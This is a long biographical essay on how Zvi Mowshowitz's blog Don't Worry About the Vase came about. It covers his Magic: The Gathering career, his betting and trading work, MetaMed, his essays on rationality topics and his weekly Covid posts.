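# The origins of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase

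## Zvi Mowshowitz before the blog, and the blog's name

*Don't Worry About the Vase* is the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, a New York writer who previously made his living from the card game Magic: The Gathering, sports betting and trading. The blog is now mainly about artificial intelligence. Mowshowitz usually publishes five posts a week, including a long update on the week's AI news, and had reached number 165 in that series by 23 April 2026. Other posts cover housing, childhood, fertility, medicine, sports, games and whatever else interests him, though he mostly avoids heavily political subjects.

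In his welcome to new subscribers, which he revised in 2026, Mowshowitz writes that the blog began with thinking and rationality, then pivoted to Covid and later to AI. He says all three rest on his own version of "the principles of rationality".

### Rationalists and LessWrong

The rationalist community consists of people who try to improve how they form beliefs and make decisions. Many of them gather around LessWrong, a forum and group blog where they publish and debate essays. Unlike the rationalism of Descartes, which ranked reason above experience, theirs puts great weight on evidence. Their central text is the sequences, a body of linked essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky meant to be read in order. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky hoped that people who learned to think well in general would then think well about AI too. The community's favourite image is the map and the territory, in which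 the map is what a person believes and the territory is the world. Rationality means correcting the map as evidence arrives and then using it to get what one values. For Mowshowitz, a rationalist is someone who values this practice and works at it.

He counts himself a member, but he also writes "I do not consider myself an Effective Altruist". Outsiders often confuse the two groups. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them read LessWrong. Mowshowitz admires much about them but regards their norms as a different culture from his own.

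### The Magic player

Magic went on sale in 1993. Two players each bring their own deck, usually sixty cards. Some are lands, which supply mana in five colours, and the rest are creatures and spells that require mana to play. A player usually wins by reducing the opponent's life from twenty to zero.

Mowshowitz discovered Magic at Stuyvesant High School in New York, but first played it at a summer programme where nobody could buy packs. He recalled in *The Origins of Zvi* (2005) that he paid a few dollars for ten common red cards and ten Mountains, then split the twenty cards with each opponent so that both could play. He won his first tournament, which drew about forty people to a comic store in Queens, with a deck that destroyed the other player's lands. In 1997 he came second in the junior division of the Pro Tour, the top series of invitation-only Magic tournaments, and won $5,000 in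 scholarship money. That finish could have taken him to the next Pro Tour, in Paris, but he recalled in *The Origins of Zvi, Part 3* that he chose to take the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, as captain of Columbia's team. He made his adult Pro Tour debut in Los Angeles in March 1998 and finished twelfth. He had built his deck alone, but arrived to find about a third of the field playing some version of it.

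He made his name building decks. Part of the job is arithmetic, since a deck needs enough lands to cast its spells but not so many that it has too few spells to cast. The harder part is forecasting, because how good a deck is depends on the decks other people bring. The builder has to guess what a few hundred strangers will play and choose cards that beat it.

Mowshowitz and eight teammates developed the deck that won Pro Tour Tokyo in March 2001. The rules allowed only cards from the most recent family of sets, and the best decks the team found kept turning out to be red. John Ormerod proposed a white and blue deck to beat them. Scott Johns replaced a card called Sleeping Potion with Fact or Fiction, a spell that gives its owner extra cards. Then Kai Budde's version of a blue, black and red deck beat the white and blue one so badly that the team dropped it. They returned to it late in testing,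 and Mowshowitz put back four copies of a small creature, Crimson Acolyte, because by then it was clear everyone would play red.

MTGTop8's *Pro Tour Tokyo 2001* lists the deck as 24 lands and four copies each of nine different spells and creatures. Crimson Acolyte and Galina's Knight both have protection from red, so red spells cannot target or damage them and red creatures cannot block them. A third creature, Voice of All, gets protection from a colour its owner chooses when it arrives. The deck therefore had twelve creatures that a red player could do little against, and a red deck uses many of its slots on spells that kill creatures. One opponent was left with a handful of removal spells and nothing to target. Another card, Meddling Mage, lets its owner name a card that nobody may cast while the Mage survives, so its value depends on how well its owner guesses what the opponent holds.

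The blue, black and red deck remained a problem. Ormerod again came up with the answer, an obscure card called Pure Reflection, and the team gave the plan ten of the fifteen slots in the sideboard, the reserve from which players swap cards between games. Mowshowitz, the champion, was far from the deck's sole author, as he generously acknowledged in *Zvi's PT Tokyo Report*. Two other players suggested its name, "The Solution", on the second day; his registration sheet had read "Holy Pikula!" Early in the event he overheard a player describing Johns's copy as a really horrible deck with four Crimson Acolytes in it.

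The forecast held up. Of the seven other decks in the top eight, at least five contained red.

His report also shows how he thought during a match. In the second round his opponent produced only blue and black mana and lost having cast little. The deck had to have a third colour, and Mowshowitz needed to work out which before sideboarding for the next game. He first guessed red, because the red version of the deck was better. Then he considered how likely each version was to get stuck like that. A red version could have cast its counterspells with blue and black mana, while a white version would have held cards, including counterspells, that needed white. He sideboarded mostly against white, hedged a little, and was right. Two rounds later, similar reasoning failed him. He used Meddling Mage to name a card he thought his opponent had three more of, instead of one he thought had nearly run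 out. The opponent had four copies of the card he hadn't named, drew one, and won.

Mowshowitz reached the final and beat Tsuyoshi Fujita in three straight games. He had decided in advance that he would lose a long game and had to attack at once. The commentator Randy Buehler thought he had read Fujita's mind, but Mowshowitz wrote in *Zvi's Pro Tour Tokyo Report, Conclusion* that he could not have predicted Fujita's sideboarding and wouldn't have believed it if someone had told him.

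Mowshowitz won one Pro Tour, in Tokyo, where he finished first in a field of 270 and earned $30,000. It is the only Pro Tour win listed on Magic.gg, the game's official site, which covers every event of his career up to 2005, and in MTG Wiki's *Zvi Mowshowitz*, which continues the record to 2019. StarCityGames' *Zvi Mowshowitz*, the author page on a strategy site that published him for years, credits him with two wins but doesn't name them. The second may be the 1999 team world championship, which he won as a member of the United States national team, but this is a guess. He had four Pro Tour top-eight finishes, including Tokyo, and in 2003 he won two Grand Prix events, the large tournaments one step below the Pro Tour.

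In 2005 Mowshowitz got the job he had wanted since he first reached the tour, an internship developing cards at Wizards of the Coast, which makes Magic. "I was born to do this," he wrote before he left New York for Seattle. He quit in April 2006. In an explanation he posted on an earlier blog, quoted by MTG Wiki, he said that he liked his colleagues, lunch, and the board games after work, but no longer enjoyed making Magic. While at Wizards he argued against printing a card called Damnation, and he later regretted not finding the argument that would have stopped it. Voters elected him to the Magic Hall of Fame in 2007, in the same class as his old teammate Budde.

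### The Magic writer

Magic.gg calls Mowshowitz "easily the most prolific writer in the history of the game". His writing career started with a mistake around 1998, when he hit reply-all on a team email without checking who was on it. One of the recipients, Frank Kusumoto of the strategy site The Dojo, asked to post the message. The next time Mowshowitz built something interesting, he sent Kusumoto the write-up. Mowshowitz recalled that he became a writer when Kusumoto put it on the front page.

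That write-up described TurboZvi, a deck built around a card called Dream Halls, and Dojo readers were soon arguing about it. One wondered whether the deck existed only to trick people into bringing the wrong sideboard cards, and Taylor (1998) replied in *Re: TurboZvi a Scam?*. Two days later, Mona (1998) praised the deck's creator in *The fad thats Zvi-ping the nation*.

By the end of 1999 he was writing about theory as well as decks. Library of Leng, an index of old Magic articles, lists his "Clear the Land and the Fundamental Turn" from that November. His analysis of My Fires, the deck he played in Chicago in 2000, ran to so many parts that he apologised for it in his Tokyo report. He went on to write columns for a series of sites. When he left StarCityGames for the internship, he was sorry to lose the freedom to write about new decks one week and pure theory or card design the next.

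*The Origins of Zvi*, the three-part memoir with which he began his farewell, would fit in on the later blog. It is long and chatty, and every few paragraphs he assesses his younger self's work. He reprints three of his teenage decks from memory and admits that he cannot get any of them to add up to sixty cards. He recalls that a magazine praised his flexible drafting in the 1997 junior final, then says he was completely wrong about how to draft and that his strategy was "a recipe for a giant train wreck". He was still writing about Magic in 2013, for StarCityGames, under titles such as "Solving Stoneblade From First Principles".

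### Gambling and trading

Accounts of how he earned a living after Magic differ on the order. In their *Fortune* profile *A kind of 'Magic'*, Hackett and Roberts (2020) write that he played poker in casinos outside Denver, then worked for the gambling industry in Las Vegas (he would say only that the job involved math), then traded at Jane Street, then ran MetaMed, a medical research company. Mowshowitz's own account, which is safer to follow, puts MetaMed before Jane Street. He gave it to Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it*, an episode of McKenzie's podcast about finance and infrastructure.

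Mowshowitz said a bettor's great advantage over a bookmaker is the option to do nothing. A bookmaker has to post a price on everything, while a bettor can look at a hundred prices and bet only on the three that interest them. He specialised in prices that follow from other prices. For example, if the home team is a two-to-one favourite and both teams together should score about 42.5 points, those two numbers largely determine how many points the home team should score. Bookmakers who took care over the main prices sometimes got the derived ones badly wrong.

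He also compared bookmakers' prices to find profitable bets. The standard American price is −110, meaning that the bettor risks $110 to win $100. A bettor who is right half the time loses an average of $5 per bet at that price, and breaking even requires being right about 52.4% of the time. Suppose that every bookmaker but one offers −110 on both sides of a football game, while the last has taken so much money from one team's fans that it offers +105 on the other team, so that a $100 bet wins $105. If the true chance is one half, that bet earns $2.50 on average, and the bettor needs no opinion about football to find it. Mowshowitz used to keep eight bookmakers' sites open on a single monitor, wait for the best-informed one to change its price, and race to bet at the others before they followed. He could often place three or four bets in time, without using any software.

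Most bookmakers get rid of winners, so part of a bettor's skill was to avoid looking skilled. A new customer who opens with an obscure bet on the Romanian third division shows the bookmaker that he is a skilled bettor.

By then he thought of himself as the best trader in the room, but at Jane Street he found that he was "the worst trader on my desk". In sports he had looked for edges of a few percent. On the new desk a safe, repeatable edge of 0.05 percent was a superb trade, and he expected rival firms to find it within weeks. With every offer, he had to ask who was selling at that price and what they knew.

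One of his examples concerns index funds, which must buy a stock when it joins the index they track. Suppose the funds will need five million shares on a known date. Traders can buy beforehand and sell to the funds at a higher price. If traders together buy one million shares, they make money. If they buy five million, the price hardly moves. If they buy ten million, there are twice as many shares for sale as the funds want, and the traders all lose money. It is easy to know that the funds will buy, but a trader also has to estimate how many other people know it and how much they have already bought.

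After Jane Street, he traded cryptocurrency for about a year. In 2020 he was designing Emergents, a digital card game in which players could trade their cards. The game did not succeed.

### The vase

The blog's title comes from a line in the film *The Matrix* (1999). Neo, the hero, visits the Oracle, a woman who can apparently see the future. She tells him not to worry about the vase. He asks what vase, turns to look for it, and knocks it over, breaking it. When he apologises and asks how she knew, she replies that the question that will really trouble him later is whether he would still have broken it if she hadn't said anything.

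Most forecasts, such as weather forecasts, don't affect what they predict, but the Oracle's forecast is one of the causes of the vase breaking. If f(p) is the chance that the vase breaks when the Oracle announces that chance as p, her announcement is accurate when f(p) = p. For the weather, the equivalent function is constant, so exactly one forecast is accurate. But suppose that Neo turns round only because the Oracle mentions a breakage. If she announces that the vase is safe, it stays safe, so f(0) = 0. If she announces that it will break, he turns and breaks it, so f(1) = 1. Since both announcements would be accurate, she can't use accuracy to choose between them, and by choosing one she decides what happens to the vase as much as she foresees it.

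Another reading is that Neo is clumsy and would have broken the vase whatever the Oracle said. Then f(0) = 1, and "the vase is safe" would have been false. Both readings fit the scene, in which she speaks, he turns, and the vase breaks. To tell them apart, we would have to see what would have happened if she had kept quiet, which nobody can observe.

At work, Mowshowitz had met the opposite of the Oracle's self-fulfilling prophecy. When too many traders act on the correct belief that index funds are about to buy, they spoil the trade and make their own forecast of a profit wrong. He doesn't explain the blog's name in his long welcome to subscribers or on its About page, so any reason offered for the choice is inference. He may have chosen it because he had spent years predicting the behavior of people who were trying to predict his. He may also simply like the film, since the same welcome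 ends with several paragraphs on the laws of the underworld in *John Wick 4*, which also stars Keanu Reeves.

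## The essays on thinking, 2015 to 2020

Mowshowitz's WordPress blog was running by June 2015, the year MetaMed closed. In one of its earliest posts, "The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing", he tried to explain why so few people had bought what the company sold. In another, "Altruism is Incomplete", he first tried to explain where he differs from effective altruists. The *List of blogs from the diaspora and rationalist movement*, last given a large update on 25 May 2017, includes the blog, along with Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex and Ben Hoffman's Compass Rose. By the end of 2017, Mowshowitz had written enough to post a selection of his best work.

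### MetaMed and the symbolic representation

MetaMed sold research to people with serious medical problems. Its staff read the literature on a client's condition, worked out which studies to believe, looked for treatments that most hospitals hadn't heard of, and wrote a report. Prices started at $5,000. Michael Vassar, a former president of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started the company in 2012 with $500,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. According to HealthWorks Collective, a health-care trade site, Mowshowitz was chief executive and led a team of about twenty. Vassar told the site that the service was for people who had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on medicine and been disappointed.

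MetaMed helped Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. His natural day is about half an hour longer than 24 hours, so his bedtime used to drift later by about three hours a week. He had tried red lights, four pillows, three mattresses and small doses of melatonin, a sleep hormone, an hour or two before bed. MetaMed suggested taking the melatonin five to seven hours before bed, an idea with little or no clinical backing, and he reported with astonishment that it worked. His case gives some idea of what a client could hope for, though it is only one case, and Yudkowsky, a friend of the founders, got his report as a demonstration.

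The company's central thesis was that people would pay at least a small fraction of what potentially life-saving information was worth to them. Suppose a patient thinks a report has a 2% chance of saving her life, and she would pay $1 million to be saved. The report is worth about $20,000 to her, so she should buy it at $5,000.

Mowshowitz wrote that experience had "conclusively falsified" this. Hundreds of people told MetaMed they believed it had the information or could get it. Most did not buy, and most of those who did chose a project much too small for their problem and haggled to make it even smaller.

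He set aside two other explanations. One was that MetaMed never had useful information to sell. He believed it did, but admitted that he was biased and that nobody would ever know for sure. The other was that MetaMed had failed to convince people. It had failed with most, usually quickly, so he counted only those who said they were convinced. He conceded that this was not a randomised trial and that the sample was not very big.

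The weak point is that those people may have said they believed it without thinking the report was worth its price. It is easy to agree with a salesman, and someone who thinks there is a 0.2% chance of rescue can honestly say that MetaMed might find something, yet value the report at $2,000 and find the price too high. Mowshowitz wrote that he had no reason to doubt what people told him, which was trusting for someone who had made his living from bets. When Yudkowsky advertised MetaMed on LessWrong, one reader described a friend with fibromyalgia who would gladly pay $5,000 for near-certain relief, but not for another literature search of unknown benefit. Another pointed out that most academic hospitals already subscribed to UpToDate, a service in which specialists summarise the research on each disease, so a patient could ask her doctor for the summary.

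Sarah Constantin, another member of the founding team, later gave a more ordinary account of the failure. She wrote that MetaMed tried to solve too many problems at once under the name of personalised medicine, and had too little expertise in biology. She never saw a clear case of doctors giving a patient an obviously wrong treatment, except when patients had run out of money and moved to worse care. MetaMed was better at finding places where standard practice lagged behind the evidence. For example, several trials support using mirrors to treat phantom limb pain, but few clinicians do it. Her account would explain weak demand without any theory about what patients secretly want.

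Mowshowitz's theory better explains what happened after a sale. The company took more than a year and over forty cases to notice that clients were judging a report by whether it looked expensive and showed visible work. One dissatisfied client produced an example of what he had hoped to get, a colourful, nicely formatted packet that was completely out of date and lacked the information he needed. The "thing" in the post's title was research that might improve the client's health, and its "symbolic representation" was whatever made the client feel that he had done everything he could. Mowshowitz took the idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that much of health care serves to show that people care.

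MetaMed adapted by learning to make clients feel listened to, putting grey-haired doctors in front of them, and laying out its reports beautifully, in the hope that the actual research would reach someone. Mowshowitz thought his colleagues cared too much to drop the research, but he expected that after enough rounds of this pressure only the symbol would remain. He thought many of the firms selling services to MetaMed had already reached that point. He left out his best examples because describing them would have meant accusing people of fraud.

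Some of this has an innocent explanation. A patient who can't check the research has to judge it some other way, and careful layout is weak evidence of careful work. Mowshowitz also allows that it is sometimes sensible to want the symbol. He had just been on an expensive holiday that he saw no value in. His wife loved it, he thought because it symbolized "Vacation" to her. In Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023), he was still discussing with the host, Spencer Greenberg, when to prefer the symbol.

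### Choices, and things that are out to get you

In the summer and autumn of 2017 Mowshowitz wrote a sequence about choices. Its early titles include "Change Is Bad", "Choices Are Bad", "Complexity Is Bad" and "Choices Are Really Bad". He argues that every option has a downside, which a person has to weigh against whatever the option adds. In textbook economics, by contrast, an extra option can't hurt, because a person can always ignore it.

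Suppose that a diner would rate each dish on a menu between 0 and 10, with every score equally likely, and that the effort of considering a dish takes away a quarter of a point. If she considers n dishes and orders the best, she can expect a score of 10n/(n + 1), less n/4 for the effort. Considering one dish gives her 4.75. Considering five gives her about 7.1, the most she can expect from this method. If she considers nineteen, she is back to 4.75.

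But she doesn't have to consider nineteen dishes. If she orders the first dish she would rate above about 7.8, she can expect a score of nearly 7.8 on a long menu after subtracting the effort of choosing, which is better than she would do by considering any fixed number of dishes. So long menus mainly hurt people who don't stop looking, and the case against choices is weaker than Mowshowitz's titles suggest. The case is stronger when somebody has designed the menu to keep people looking.

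"Out to Get You", from September 2017, is about businesses, websites and causes that will take as much of a person's time, attention and money as they can. Mowshowitz gives four possible responses. With a casino, for example, a gambler can stay away ("Get Gone"), bring $100 and no cards so that he can accept the worst possible loss ("Get Compact"), learn to beat the game ("Get Ready"), or decide that the evening is worth whatever it costs ("Get Got"). Mowshowitz had already chosen the first response for Facebook in a set of posts that spring. The obvious objection is that treating the world as a series of traps is tiring and makes it hard to trust even people who deserve it. The advice works best for businesses that earn more the longer a person stays.

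"Slack" followed a week later. In his 2026 welcome to subscribers, Mowshowitz still recommends it to anyone who will read only one of his older posts. He defines slack as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior" and says lack of it "compounds and traps". If two people with the same job and car each get a $600 repair bill, the one with savings can pay it. The other has to borrow at a high rate, or go without the car and lose shifts, and so has even less slack when the next bill comes. People with slack can wait for a better deal, plan years ahead, tell the truth when it is awkward, or waste an afternoon.

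The sentence "You can afford it" makes Mowshowitz angriest. People who must always share their spare money learn to spend it or hide it, and people who always get extra work when they have free time learn to look busy. He thinks people should ask whether something is worth it, and use affordability only to rule things out. He makes exceptions for emergencies, since a person about to be run over or evicted has to use everything she has.

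A LessWrong reader objected that the definition sounded like a synonym for freedom and proposed defining slack as keeping some of a resource spare. Mowshowitz agreed that his wording could be better and offered "Freedom provided by having spare resources" as a decent second attempt. Another reader said that she was happier and more productive when extremely busy, and that deliberate constraints helped her. He partly addressed this in the next part of the sequence, "Bring Back the Sabbath", where he argues for a regular day free of both work and choice. A Sabbath is a strict constraint, but it protects the rest of a person's time from other people's demands.

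Other readers supplied the arithmetic that Mowshowitz had left out. One, an engineer, said that any system of connected parts does the most work at about 60% of its maximum load. Another looked for the source of this claim and found queueing theory, along with a figure of 80%. In the simplest queueing model, jobs arrive at random and one worker handles them. If she is busy for a fraction u of the time, a job that needs an hour of her work takes 1/(1 − u) hours on average from arrival to completion. That is two and a half hours if she is busy 60% of the time, five hours at 80% and twenty at 95%. The formula doesn't single out any percentage as best, and she does finish more jobs as u rises. But losing her last bit of idle time delays jobs far more than one might expect, which is close to what Mowshowitz was saying.

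### Betting ideas

In "Zeroing Out", from November 2017, Mowshowitz generalised a betting technique, arguing that it is much easier to find a bias in a complex model and work from there than to build a more accurate model. A bookmaker's price on a football game already reflects injuries, weather and recent form, and a bettor who starts from nothing has to match all of that before he can improve on it. But suppose he notices that the public overrates famous teams, so that bets on their opponents win 54% of the time, when he needs only 52.4% to break even. He can accept everything else in the price and correct this one error, earning an average of $3.40 on each $110 bet.

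He may have found a pattern in noise. A bettor who tests a hundred useless rules will find about five that pass the usual 5% significance test. Even with only one rule, he would need nearly 4,000 bets before the gap between 54% and 52.4% was twice its standard error. His case is stronger if he can explain the bias, for example by showing that fans bet on the team they love. Without such an explanation, he is trusting a small sample over a price that many well-informed people have had a chance to correct.

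Once a bettor has an edge, he still has to decide how much to stake. "The Kelly Criterion", from October 2018, is Mowshowitz's explanation of a formula that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

Here f is the fraction of the bankroll to stake, p is the chance of winning, and b is the net odds, meaning the profit on a winning $1 bet. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because the results multiply, the long-run growth rate depends on the average logarithm, p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). Setting its derivative to zero gives Kelly's formula.

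At even odds (b = 1) with a 60% chance of winning, f is 0.6 − 0.4, so the bettor stakes 20% of his bankroll. The table shows the results of other stakes on the same bet, including what $1,000 becomes after 100 bets if he wins exactly 60.

| Stake | Expected log growth per bet | $1,000 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | about $4,500 |
| 20% | 0.020 | about $7,500 |
| 40% | −0.002 | about $780 |

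A bettor who stakes 40% of his bankroll each time loses money, even though the bet is good and he wins as often as he should. Each bet still adds 8% to his expected bankroll, but that gain comes from a few enormous winning streaks that he will probably never see.

In practice the bettor has to estimate p. If he thinks it is 60%, he will stake 20%, but if it is really 55%, he should stake only 10%, and the larger stake eliminates all of his growth. Many gamblers therefore stake half the Kelly amount or less. Judging by the first row of the table, staking half keeps about three quarters of the growth. Economists have an older objection, that maximising the logarithm of wealth is a matter of taste, and that a cautious person may reasonably want less risk than Kelly betting involves, however well he knows the odds.

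### Moral mazes

In December 2019 Mowshowitz began a sequence that he has described as essentially a book. It starts from *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall's study based on interviews with managers at a handful of American companies. Mowshowitz uses "maze" to mean an organisation whose managers have come to care about its internal politics above everything else.

The argument begins with the difficulty of measuring a manager's work. A machinist can be judged by whether his parts fit, but a manager several layers up makes decisions, and he may have a different job by the time their results are known. His boss has to judge him by other things, such as loyalty and whether he seems like the right sort of person. For example, a factory manager might skip maintenance for two years. His costs look good, he gets promoted, and the machines break down under his successor.

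Many able people then compete for each senior post. Where they are about equally good at the job, the one willing to give up the most for advancement has the advantage, so the people who rise tend to have given up family time, candour and concern for the product. They then choose whom to promote. Mowshowitz thinks they come to see politics as good in itself and side with one another against anyone who behaves differently. A person in a maze has no slack, because he could have used anything he holds back to get ahead.

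If mazes waste this much effort, competitors should take their customers. Mowshowitz replies that they do, but slowly, because large organisations have advantages of size and people from one maze prefer to deal with people from another. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because he can attribute both a big company's failure and its survival to its being a maze. He is also more convincing about how mazes form than about how much of the economy they make up. The evidence for that broader claim is thin, since the managers Jackall studied worked in a few firms in the early 1980s, and plenty of large companies still make products that work, including aeroplanes.

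In December 2020 he gave one idea from the sequence its own post, "Motive Ambiguity". In one of the post's examples, a man who takes his wife to a restaurant they both love pleases her, but she can't tell whether he was thinking of her or of himself. If he takes her to one that she loves and he hates, she knows he was thinking of her. The evening is worse overall, and he chose the restaurant because it was worse for him. In a company, a manager who finds a way to raise profits without poisoning the river leaves his boss wondering whether he cares about the river, while one who is happy to poison it shows that he puts profits first.

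An economist would call this costly signalling and might defend it. Proof of loyalty can be worth a bad dinner, especially early in a marriage, when the couple have little other evidence of it. The defence is weaker for the river, because the manager's signal harms the people who drink the water.

### Simulacra levels

The French philosopher Jean Baudrillard described four stages by which an image loses touch with reality. Ben Hoffman and others in the rationalist community turned these stages into a scale for statements, which Mowshowitz developed in a series of posts in 2020. His quick version, which he warns is not precise, uses the sentence "There's a lion across the river" as its example.

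At level 1 the speaker means that there is a lion across the river. At level 2 he means that he doesn't want people to cross, and he will say "lion" whether or not there is one. At level 3 he is showing that he belongs with the popular people, who are too cool to cross. At level 4 he is a politician whose advisers have found that opposition to crossing appeals to undecided voters.

The levels differ in what would make the speaker stop saying there is a lion across the river. At level 1 he stops when the lion leaves, at level 2 when he wants people to cross, at level 3 when his friends change their minds, and at level 4 when a new poll gives him reason to. A liar at level 2 still depends on listeners who think that "lion" means a lion, so he has to keep his story believable, but by level 4 nobody involved may have looked across the river.

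The scale sorts statements by motive, but the words are the same at every level, and a speaker can have several motives at once, as Mowshowitz accepts. It is therefore very easy to put one's own side at level 1, put one's opponents at level 3 and stop listening to them. If there really is a lion, someone who mentions it only to fit in with his friends is still right. The levels help to predict what people will say next, but finding out whether a statement is true still requires checking the evidence.

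### Where the ideas came from

Many of these ideas came from rationalists. The claim about health care came from Hanson and the levels came from Hoffman, while the worry about symbols replacing things is related to the community's distinction between map and territory. Mowshowitz also adopted the community's habit of opening an essay by stating how confident the author is. "Slack" begins with "Strong beliefs strongly held after much thought, but hard to explain well". He also picked up the community's fondness for private vocabulary. One LessWrong reader told him that his posts always contained valuable ideas and were usually worth the effort, but that reading him was like "trying to make sense of postmodernist slam poetry". Mowshowitz thanked the reader, said that others probably had the same trouble, and asked for more detail.

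Games and trading taught him to ask what the other players want and how much a mistake would hurt. The Kelly formula and "Zeroing Out" come directly from betting, and a bettor who can wait for a good price has slack. MetaMed was his main example of people paying for something other than what they said they wanted. He also first saw there what he would later read about in Jackall. When MetaMed hired outsiders for jobs it couldn't specify completely, he wrote, they mostly did things that looked like the job and kept collecting their pay until someone checked.

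## The weekly Covid posts

Mowshowitz had been publishing occasional essays for nearly five years when Covid reached New York. He had already warned his friends and coworkers about the virus, but he published nothing about it until 2 March 2020, when he posted "Coronavirus is Here". He later explained that until then he had thought "who am I to say something?" On 17 April he published the first of his weekly Covid posts, without realising that he was starting a series.

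### March and April 2020

In *Taking Initial Viral Load Seriously*, Mowshowitz considered whether people get less ill if their initial dose of the virus is small. The virus multiplies while the immune system prepares, and a dose a thousand times smaller needs ten more doublings to reach the same level, which gives the body more time. He thought the effect was probably large, but was very unsure, and wanted researchers to test it by infecting volunteers. The economist Arnold Kling quoted him in *Zvi Mowshowitz on viral load* after a commenter pointed out the post.

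Robin Hanson went further, arguing that if small doses are safer, people could deliberately catch the virus in small doses, which might cut deaths by a factor of 3 to 30. He and Mowshowitz debated the proposal online for ninety minutes on 29 March. Hanson wrote in *Reply to Cowen On Variolation* that Mowshowitz had seemed to basically agree with him, while a LessWrong post, *What is the impact of varying infectious dose of COVID-19*, said that they had drawn opposite recommendations from roughly the same data. Two months later Mowshowitz conceded that Hanson's plan was better than what governments were doing, but added that a government able to carry it out could do something even better. He credits the debate with making him write more.

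By 11 April politicians and journalists were repeating a forecast of about 60,000 American deaths from a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. The model considered four measures: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home, and restricting travel. It assumed that any three of them would work about as well as the much harsher lockdown in Wuhan. It predicted that New York's last Covid death would be on 20 May. Mowshowitz pointed out that, because deaths come about three weeks after infection, this would require that nobody in the state catch the virus after April. He titled his post "Seemingly Popular Covid-19 Model is Obvious Nonsense". The official American death count passed 100,000 before the end of May.

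He had first written a separate post arguing that a model that is definitely wrong anywhere is useless everywhere. The second commenter objected that people might still need such a model if it was the best they had, and gave this one as an example. The objection is reasonable in general, but a planner who knows a forecast is far too optimistic can at least stop treating it as the most likely outcome.

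### The post of 17 April

The first weekly post began with data from the Covid Tracking Project, which collected the states' daily reports. Mowshowitz copied the counts of positive tests, negative tests and deaths into a public spreadsheet and separated New York and New Jersey from the rest of the country.

He assumed that almost nobody was making up numbers, but that a number might not measure what it was supposed to. The count of positive tests mostly reflected how many tests a state was running, so he preferred the percentage that came back positive. Even that was of little use once it reached about 50%, which he thought was close to the maximum. Death counts were useful where hospitals had room, but where hospitals were full, many people died at home and were not counted.

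New York State had counted 7,067 deaths by 9 April. If the virus killed 1% of those it infected, about 700,000 people had caught it by 19 March. Mowshowitz assumed that infections doubled once more, to 1.4 million, before the state locked down on 22 March, and then rose by 700,000 in each of five five-day periods. That gave a total of 4.9 million infections, about a quarter of the state's population.

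He also tried a calculation that took official figures at face value, including Governor Andrew Cuomo's estimate that each case was now infecting 0.9 other people. The 12,192 deaths counted so far implied 1.2 million infections three weeks earlier. Mowshowitz assumed that half of those infections came in the last five days of that count, and that new infections then fell by 10% in each of the next four five-day periods. He put the total at 2.4 million, or 12% of the state, and called it a hard lower bound. The steps he lists add up to nearly 3.1 million, or 16%.

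His final ranges were wide, at 10% to 40% for the state and 15% to 60% for the city. A week later, antibody tests came back positive for 13.85% of people in the state and 21.2% in the city. Both results were inside his ranges but near the bottom, and the state health commissioner's guess of 10% to 20% had been better. The survey will have missed some recent infections, because antibodies take time to appear. But Mowshowitz had also read too much into swab tests of pregnant women and concluded that well over 38% of the city must have had the virus. He assumed that people test positive only briefly, when they can keep testing positive for weeks.

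He opened by warning that the subject was even farther outside his supposed expertise than those of his earlier Covid posts. He expressed his confidence in terms of how surprised he would be. An infection rate of 5% outside New York and New Jersey wouldn't surprise him, and 10% would surprise but not shock him. When a reader asked what he would bet on, he said he didn't feel good about betting on more people dying.

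Later posts usually forecast only the next week, and printed each forecast beside the result. The last few, *Covid 2/2/23* (2023), *Covid 2/16/23* (2023) and *Covid 2/23/23* (2023), give these figures for the United States:

| Post | Cases forecast | Cases reported | Deaths forecast | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 223,000 | 229,000 | 3,300 | 3,437 |
| 16 February | 220,000 | 225,000 | 2,750 | 2,823 |
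| 23 February | 210,000 | 210,000 | 2,625 | 2,396 |

These weeks were easy to predict because both numbers were falling slowly, and anyone who extended the trend would have done about as well. Mowshowitz also corrected the reported numbers by hand. In the last week he cut Arizona's 23,000 cases to 4,000, because the state had obviously reported a backlog, and changed Colorado's negative death count to zero.

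### "My Current Model"

On 31 May 2020 Mowshowitz set out his beliefs about Covid in "Covid-19: My Current Model", warning that he would not argue for them there. His main advice was to stop sorting activities into safe and risky. A few activities, such as talking to someone at close range indoors, carry most of a person's risk, so avoiding one of them does more good than disinfecting a hundred parcels. He thought that being outdoors cut the risk by a factor of five to ten and that surfaces were "mostly harmless". Readers found possible counterexamples, including a hospital outbreak in South Africa in which a nurse may have carried the virus from one patient to another. Mowshowitz replied that the surface in that case was a person, which seemed important. He was right about surfaces. In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the chance of infection from touching a contaminated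 surface at less than 1 in 10,000.

In the post, Mowshowitz also updated his answers to predictions that Scott Alexander had published in late April. He treated the predictions like a market, "buying" when he thought Alexander's probability was too low and "selling" when he thought it was too high.

| Prediction for 2020 | Alexander | Mowshowitz, 31 May | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300,000 US deaths | 50% | about 30% | No |
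| Fewer than 3 million US deaths | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| US has the highest official death toll | 80% | just over 90% | Yes |
| China's official cases reach 100,000 | 70% | just under 40% | No |
| An approved vaccine reaches 10,000 people in a rich country | 50% | about 50% | Yes |
| Scientists agree that hydroxychloroquine works | 20% | 10% | No |

He was closer than Alexander on five of the six, though he had another month of news and could see Alexander's answers. He did worse elsewhere. He had lowered the estimated chance of a catastrophic autumn wave, which did come, from 30% to 20%. On 31 May he wrote that he would no longer lower it, but he didn't give a new number.

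The hydroxychloroquine prediction led to a bet. Gunnar Zarncke, a reader who thought the drug might work if people took it early enough, put $10 against Mowshowitz's $30. Mowshowitz pointed out that he would win even if the drug worked, as long as scientists didn't agree that it did, and gave Zarncke a few days to back out. Zarncke stayed in and later announced that he had lost.

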